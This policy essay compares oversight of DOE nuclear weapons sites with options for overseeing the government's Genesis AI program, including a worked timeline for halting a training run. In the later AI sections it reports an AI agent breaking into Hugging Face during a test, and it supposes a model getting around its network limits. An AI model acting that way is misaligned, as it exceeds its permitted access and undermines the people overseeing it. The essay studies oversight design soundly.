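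DOE and the NRC then disagreed about the cost. DOE estimated that it would spend $7 million to $23 million preparing the three sites for NRC regulation, and perhaps $75 million more at Berkeley. Jones (1999), testifying for GAO in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, disputed the Berkeley figure. It was the cost of dismantling two disused particle accelerators, which the laboratory intended to do anyway. DOE had taken the number from a 1992 report, although the laboratory had supplied newer data that cut it by about half. The NRC also had no authority over accelerators at the time.

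Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC before Dicus, asked her staff what regulation would add if the facilities were already safe. Carl Paperiello, who ran the office responsible for the trials, answered that it would add a defined process, openness and public confidence. The trials covered three fairly safe facilities, so they could support only this modest claim. Dicus, then a commissioner, warned at the same meeting that many other DOE facilities were not as safe as the NRC would like, and that regulating them would be "very costly." She was cautioning about the budget, but those facilities' safety shortcomings were also the best reason to regulate them.

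### Why DOE dropped the plan

In August 1998 the Department of Energy still told the board that it expected "clear benefits" from outside regulation. Six months later Bill Richardson, the third Secretary to handle the question, wrote to Congress that DOE would not ask for the legislation. He said the trials had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them. GAO thought this contradicted the results of the trials.

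Congress had asked the board for its own view. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) argued against a regulator on several grounds:

- **Delay.** Licensing allows adversarial hearings and court appeals, and opponents of nuclear weapons could use them to hold up a plant for years. The board cited a private uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana that had spent several years in a licensing case that failed.
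- **Penalties.** Denying a license would stop defense work that the president and Congress had ordered, and a fine on DOE would only take money away from safety.
- **Cost.** The board had spent about $127 million in nine years, less than the NRC expected to spend in one.
- **Results.** The board had issued 38 recommendations, and no Secretary had rejected any of them.

The board also complained that a regulator has no stake in the success of the enterprise it regulates. This was an odd objection, since Congress had created the board to get reviewers without a stake in production. The board itself had an interest in the outcome, because O'Leary's plan would have abolished it.

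The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had shaped the 1988 law, was a powerful ally of the board. It had already warned that lawyers, judges and outside parties could burden the weapons program. A House bill of March 2000 to put the weapons sites under the NRC failed. Congress later asked DOE for a plan covering only its non-defense science laboratories. *Proposed Approach for NRC Regulation of DOE's Science Laboratories*, by the NRC's Virgilio (2002), proposed how the NRC could regulate them, but DOE still regulates most of their nuclear safety itself.

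By 1999 the idea had few determined backers. DOE no longer wanted a regulator, and the board had never wanted one. The NRC said it could do the job with new money and staff, but it was not seeking the role.

### New Mexico and the Los Alamos drums

Since a 1984 court ruling put DOE under hazardous-waste law, states have had some of the powers the board lacks. Much of the waste from weapons work contains toxic chemicals as well as plutonium, and the chemicals bring it under state law. New Mexico therefore issues hazardous-waste permits for Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.

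In 2026 New Mexico used both its permit and its enforcement powers over some 2,600 drums of waste still at Los Alamos, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. It ordered DOE to inventory all the waste and to remove it by December 31, 2031, or face possible fines of $5,000 a day. It also moved to revoke the repository's permit, threatening stiffer sanctions unless DOE committed to dealing with the drums. James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, said DOE had negotiated for much of 2026 without signing a settlement.

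The board could not have done any of this. It could have recommended moving the drums, and DOE could have accepted the recommendation and then missed its deadline. But DOE has missed deadlines under the state's authority as well. People began to worry about the drums in 2000, when a wildfire forced the evacuation of Los Alamos. After another fire in 2011, DOE agreed to give them priority, but it missed a 2014 deadline to finish the job. A drum from Los Alamos burst that year and closed the repository, so the state could hardly have enforced the deadline by insisting on more shipments.

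The fines are too small to matter much. At $5,000 a day they come to about $1.8 million a year, or roughly 0.02 percent of what DOE has requested for its cleanup office. The state's control over the repository's permit is the stronger threat, because more than a dozen sites send waste there. But closing the repository would leave the Los Alamos drums with nowhere to go, and the state is keeping it open while officials draft a new permit and hold hearings. Los Alamos shipped a record 89 loads in the year to September 2026, more than double the previous year's total. State pressure may have helped, though the shipments came before the order.

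### Britain's license for Aldermaston

The company AWE designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston in southern England. Since 1997 it has needed a license from the civilian nuclear regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which also licenses power stations. AWE must write a safety case, much like DOE's safety basis, and get the regulator's consent for important steps. The regulator can order AWE to shut down a process and can prosecute it. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million after a worker narrowly escaped injury in an electrical accident.

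AWE has had long delays despite being licensed. In 2014 it missed a legal deadline for treating radioactive waste stored in drums, and the regulator issued a formal notice requiring improvements. A new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield, AWE's other main site, ran years late and far over budget. DOE's unlicensed projects have also run late and over budget, so we can't infer much about licensing from AWE's delays.

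| Power | The board | New Mexico | Britain's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a report | Yes, but with no penalty if DOE ignores it | Yes, on hazardous waste | Yes |
| Set a binding deadline for physical work | No | Yes, on hazardous waste | Yes |
| Stop an operation | No | Only handling of hazardous waste | Yes |
| Punish a violation | No | Fines | Prosecution |
| Control radiation safety in a plutonium building | Can only recommend | No | Yes |
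| Judge the design of a warhead | No | No | No, the defense ministry does |

### Secrecy, defense and cost

The need for secrecy is a weak argument against a regulator. Inspectors can hold security clearances, as they do at Aldermaston, and the NRC already licenses the private American plants that make fuel for Navy submarines. A regulator's order to shut down a plant works even if the public can't read it, so secrecy does more damage to an adviser that relies on publicity, as Senator Glenn warned in 1987.

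The danger of delay is more serious. Britain has kept its warheads in service under a civilian regulator for almost 30 years, which is good evidence against the board's fear that licensing could cripple a weapons program. But British law doesn't give opponents the right to a trial-like hearing before the regulator issues a license, and the board worried most about those hearings. Congress could grant licensing powers without such hearings, or let the president overrule the regulator in the interest of national defense. Work that the regulator found unsafe would then stop unless the president overruled it, whereas under present law it continues unless the Secretary decides to act.

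The board's point about fines also depends on who pays them. The NRC told Congress that it could license DOE, its contractor or both. When the British court fined AWE, a private consortium was running the company. The government took AWE back in 2021, so a similar fine today would come out of public money.

A cost of $200 million in the 1990s might be $400 million now. That is almost ten times the board's budget, but about 1 percent of what DOE has requested for its weapons and cleanup offices. Compliance would cost more, and part of that money would pay for repairs that DOE has put off. A regulator can order those repairs, but Congress still has to provide the money.

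### Is an adviser told more?

Defenders of the board argue that people speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. A. J. Eggenberger, then the vice chairman, told senators in the board's third year that its recommendations were in many ways "stronger" than regulation, because the Secretary of Energy was cooperating completely. The board did get unusual access, and its staff sat in on the private deliberations of the warhead safety studies at Pantex for about 25 years. A regulator with the power to punish might never have gotten that access.

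But the staff had that access only while DOE chose to give it, and DOE cut it back in 2018 and again in 2026. A 2018 review found that the board's relations with the department were at an "all-time low" (Leone 2018, *DNFSB Has 'Underperformed'; Relationship With DOE at 'All-Time Low,' New Report Says*). DOE's laboratory directors had complained in 2017 that the board had in effect become a regulator, so it was attracting the suspicion a regulator would, even though it lacked a regulator's powers.

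An operator that needs a license has to supply information to get one, but DOE can ignore the board's questions and go ahead with the work. Binding powers still don't guarantee good information. New Mexico had regulated the Los Alamos waste for decades and was still demanding a full inventory of it in 2026, though the state can fine DOE for failing to provide one.

It would also have been harder to leave a regulator without members. The board's vacancies now spare DOE some trouble, but if DOE needed the board's approval to start up a new plutonium plant, empty seats would delay the startup and give the White House a reason to fill them.

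## Could a board like this oversee a government-run AI project?

A board with the same powers could watch a government-run AI project and publish what it found, but its ordinary procedure would probably be too slow to stop a training run, the weeks or months of computing in which a model learns. The Department of Energy (DOE) already runs and polices an AI program, much as it does the weapons sites. But AI has no equivalent of the dose limits and written rules that the board relies on. Congress would also have to close the gaps that let DOE withhold documents and presidents leave seats empty.

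### Government projects and private ones

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main AI program that the government runs itself, on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares it with the Manhattan Project and puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of a platform that joins DOE's supercomputers with cloud systems. Scientists will use the platform to train models on federal data, run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and direct automated laboratories.

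DOE's first-year Genesis Mission portfolio has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress turned down a $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office.

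Genesis is a science program, not an attempt to build a machine smarter than people, but that distinction could become less clear. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that Congress separately gave DOE $150 million to spend through September 2026 on an effort that includes "self-improving" models.

All the oversight Trump set up for Genesis is internal. The Secretary keeps the platform secure and reports to the president once a year on its status, users, research results, partnerships and needs. Trump did not ask for reports of accidents or model misbehavior, and he named no outside safety reviewer.

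Some of this work overlaps with the weapons complex. Savannah River National Laboratory, where a glovebox caught fire in October 2026, has a role in Genesis, and DOE is studying whether old cleanup sites could host AI infrastructure, according to the Department of Energy's *Reenvisioning EM* (2026). If a plutonium plant relied on an AI tool for safety, the existing board could ask about it. The board would have no authority over a data center next door, because it would not be a defense nuclear facility.

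Most of the other plans concern private companies.

| Program or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check the AI | Would it reach a government project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Running | DOE | It is one |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Before the Senate | DOE | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House | Commerce Department and licensed assessors | Probably not |
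| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Department of Homeland Security | No, unless the project earned $500 million a year |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Unveiled in September | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unclear |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal and outside auditors | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced in October | No stated oversight powers | Unclear |

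Under the first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), DOE would test any system that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does). A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. But the duty falls on a "person" who builds a system for use in commerce, and courts usually presume that the word does not include the federal government. The bill would not require anyone outside DOE to test DOE's own models.

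*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the sponsors, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote in September 2026. They also want the Secretary to propose ways of managing superintelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and escape their control. One option they list is "potential nationalization." If Congress chose nationalization and gave the job to DOE, the same department would both build and evaluate the most dangerous systems.

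The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers only private firms. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of four officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He did not say what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Its job is to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, which resembles the two duties Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

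Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. It is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

No known published proposal names the board as a model for AI oversight. The closest is Representative Ro Khanna's call for an agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, reported in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He presumably meant licensing agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want a department that approves AI systems before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The comparison that follows is therefore an inference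 from the board's record.

### What would carry over

Congress created the board because the Secretary of Energy was responsible both for producing nuclear weapons and for judging whether production was safe. Genesis has the same conflict, since DOE runs the platform, sets its security rules and reports to a president who ordered a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development.

The board's engineers already hold security clearances, so secrecy would not keep them out of a government AI project. But it would limit publicity, which is the board's main source of pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. A government project could classify a similar event, and then only a few congressional committees might hear of it.

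DOE's weapons contractors run government-owned plants, but Genesis partners bring their own property. Companies supply computing and models, and teams that win awards typically keep their inventions while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A company could let DOE use a model without handing over the weights. As with the weapons contractors, an AI board's access would depend on what DOE's lawyers wrote into each partnership.

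Resident inspectors could work at an AI laboratory, but they would learn much less by walking around than inspectors do at Pantex. They would need accounts on the systems where researchers log tests and failures. The board's loss of access to the Nevada databases shows how easily an operator can shut out an inspector who depends on a password. Like the nuclear board, an AI board would have far more to watch than it could cover.

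The duty to answer would be the easiest feature to copy, because a Secretary can accept or reject advice about a model in the same kind of letter as advice about a sprinkler tank. Publishing findings would need more care than it does for a fire, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment might help someone repeat it. Inspectors could publish what failed and how managers responded, but leave out the method of escape.

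### What would not

The board can say that a building is dangerous in terms DOE accepts, as when it compared DOE's own dose estimate for the Los Alamos plutonium building with DOE's guideline. When it objected to the new safety rules in 2020, it could list specific requirements for DOE to keep or adopt in Part 830 and the related orders and standards, and it did so in the Federal Register notice.

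Nobody could yet write the equivalent about an AI model. Under a framework Senator Maria Cantwell published in October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would still have to develop the safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senate negotiators have discussed making developers prove that they take "reasonable" precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

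Hawley and Blumenthal set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. They also define a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes two pages when asked for one, so the number of such incidents would be a poor measure of danger.

Oversight may become harder. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of leading AI developers, said of the newest models that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

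Nuclear safety does differ from AI safety here, but the difference is easy to overstate. When DOE and the board disagreed over tritium doses at Savannah River, both sides could argue in numbers, but that didn't settle the dispute. The early board also found DOE's standards in poor shape and made them the subject of one of its first recommendations.

An AI board could likewise start by asking the project to write its own safety basis. Managers would list what might go wrong in a training run, name a control for each danger, and commit to staying within those controls. If they promised that no model in training could reach the internet, an inspector could check that without knowing how the model works. This process would still miss a dangerous behavior that nobody had listed, as it missed the chemical reaction in the Los Alamos waste drum in 2014.

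The board's pace would be harder to adapt. A recommendation typically takes five years to close. A plutonium building changes little in that time, but the Associated Press described AI as going in two years from simple research help to solving complex, multistep problems on its own. A recommendation about one model could easily still be open after several of its successors had been replaced. When a safety system fails, plutonium stays where it is unless a fire or a spill carries it out, but a copy of a model's weights can leave a building over a network, and closing the building afterward would not bring it back.

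### Halting a training run

Suppose Congress has created an AI board with exactly the nuclear board's powers and enough members to act, and DOE starts a 120-day training run on March 1, 2027. Two weeks later, an inspector reports that an early version of the model got around a limit on its network access during a test. The staff investigate for another two weeks, and the board decides that DOE should halt the run until it understands what happened. Suppose also that the board acts quickly and nobody asks for an extension.

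| Step | Limit | Date in 2027 | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports the incident | None | March 15 | 14 |
| Board sends draft recommendation | None | March 29 | 28 |
| Secretary's comments due | 30 days | April 28 | 58 |
| Board publishes the final text | "Promptly" | May 4 | 64 |
| Secretary answers | 45 days | June 18 | 109 |
| Run ends | | June 29 | 120 |
| Plan due, if the Secretary accepts | 90 days | September 16 | 199 |

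If the Secretary accepts on the last permitted day and stops the run at once, the halt prevents the last 11 days of a 120-day run. The Secretary could also accept on June 18 and promise to explain the halt in the plan due on September 16. The run would finish before then, and DOE would have met every deadline.

If the Secretary refuses, the board might reaffirm its advice on June 28. The Secretary's final decision would then be due on July 28, a month after the model was finished, and DOE could already be using the model. One 45-day extension would move the Secretary's first answer to August 2, also after the run ends.

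The Secretary could stop the run on the day the draft recommendation arrived, and a worried Secretary would do so. The deadlines matter when the Secretary disagrees or prefers not to decide.

One of the nuclear board's two faster tools is the reporting requirement, which would let an AI board demand an account of the incident within three days. Someone at DOE would then have to explain in writing why it was safe to continue. However, DOE is often slow to answer such demands and faces no penalty for being late.

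The board could also declare an "imminent or severe threat" and go straight to the president, skipping the draft and the 45 days. It would have to judge the severity of one odd test result without an agreed way to measure it. The president would have no deadline to respond, and might have launched the project. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

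Some of the pending bills would allow faster action. Under the FRONTIER Act, WLRN reports, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." But neither that power nor the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act seems to apply to a project that DOE runs itself.

### Access and jurisdiction in a new law

The nuclear board's law sets no deadline for DOE to hand over information, and in 2026 DOE used that gap to leave requests unanswered. A law for an AI board could give DOE five working days to answer a request and treat silence as a refusal that the Secretary must explain to Congress. The law could also list what the board may see, including test results, incident logs, drafts of safety rules and unfinished models, and require every partner company to accept the same terms before it joins the project.

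DOE and the companies would object that each extra person with access makes theft more likely, and stolen weights might do more damage than any problem an inspector would find. This is a good reason to make inspectors examine a model in the project's own secure rooms and leave without a copy, but it does not justify withholding test results. Officials might also respond to a five-day limit by refusing everything on the fourth day, but Congress would at least see a list of refusals.

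DOE also restricted the nuclear board by disputing what it covered, from low-hazard buildings in 2018 to the Pantex electrical testers in 2026. AI bills already have similar gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that an operator offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Only two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

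A better law would cover the training and testing of powerful models wherever it happens, even if no one outside ever uses them. If DOE and the board disagreed about what the law covered, DOE would share the information first and argue afterward, and a court would settle the dispute.

Covering an activity would give the board too much to review. Few of Genesis's projects are likely to be dangerous, and a small staff could spend years on models that predict the strength of alloys. Congress would need to set a threshold, which developers could then design around. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary may propose a new threshold, but it takes effect only if both chambers approve it by law. Letting the board vote publicly to add systems would be faster, but it would give the board some control over its own jurisdiction, a power DOE accuses the nuclear board of claiming.

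### Vacancies

Congress requires the White House to report on empty seats, but this did not keep the nuclear board's seats filled. Congress could let members stay until their successors arrive, as it once did, but that might again leave the board stuck with members who cannot work together.

Congress could also discourage vacancies by barring DOE from starting any training run above a set size while the board lacked a quorum. A president who wanted the run would then have to nominate members. However, senators who disliked the project could stall it by refusing to confirm anyone, and a president could fill the seats with people who would never object. The first risk seems tolerable if the law lets the president waive the bar in writing for a few months at a time. Qualification rules would reduce the second a little, though the nuclear board's members must be recognized experts and one chairman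 still proposed abolishing it.

The law should also name the staff official who can demand reports when the board has no members, rather than rely on a disputable delegation like the one Summers left in 2025. One objection is that an official the Senate never confirmed would be giving orders to a cabinet secretary. Courts might accept this for requests for information but probably not for an order to halt work.

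### Refusals

DOE faced few consequences for refusing the tritium recommendation, and even fewer for accepting Recommendation 2020-1 and letting the remaining work stall. A new law could require the Secretary to sign a new decision to finish or abandon the work whenever an accepted recommendation missed its date. Big jobs do take years, so Secretaries might sign dozens of these decisions, and committees might stop reading them.

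A recommendation to halt a training run needs a different rule. The Secretary could have three days to answer while the run is paused, and a refusal would go to the president and the congressional committees the same day. The pause would end after ten days unless the Secretary or the president extended it. Engineers can usually resume training from a saved copy, so a false alarm would leave expensive computers idle for ten days but would not destroy the work.

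Critics could fairly say that a compulsory ten-day pause would turn the board from an adviser into a regulator, and that researchers would tell its inspectors less. But DOE has withheld documents from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which cannot halt work, so giving up that power does not reliably ensure openness. The lack of agreed measures is a more serious problem, because members could halt a run on a hunch and nobody could prove them wrong. Congress might limit the board to one such pause per run and require a signed statement of what the inspectors saw.
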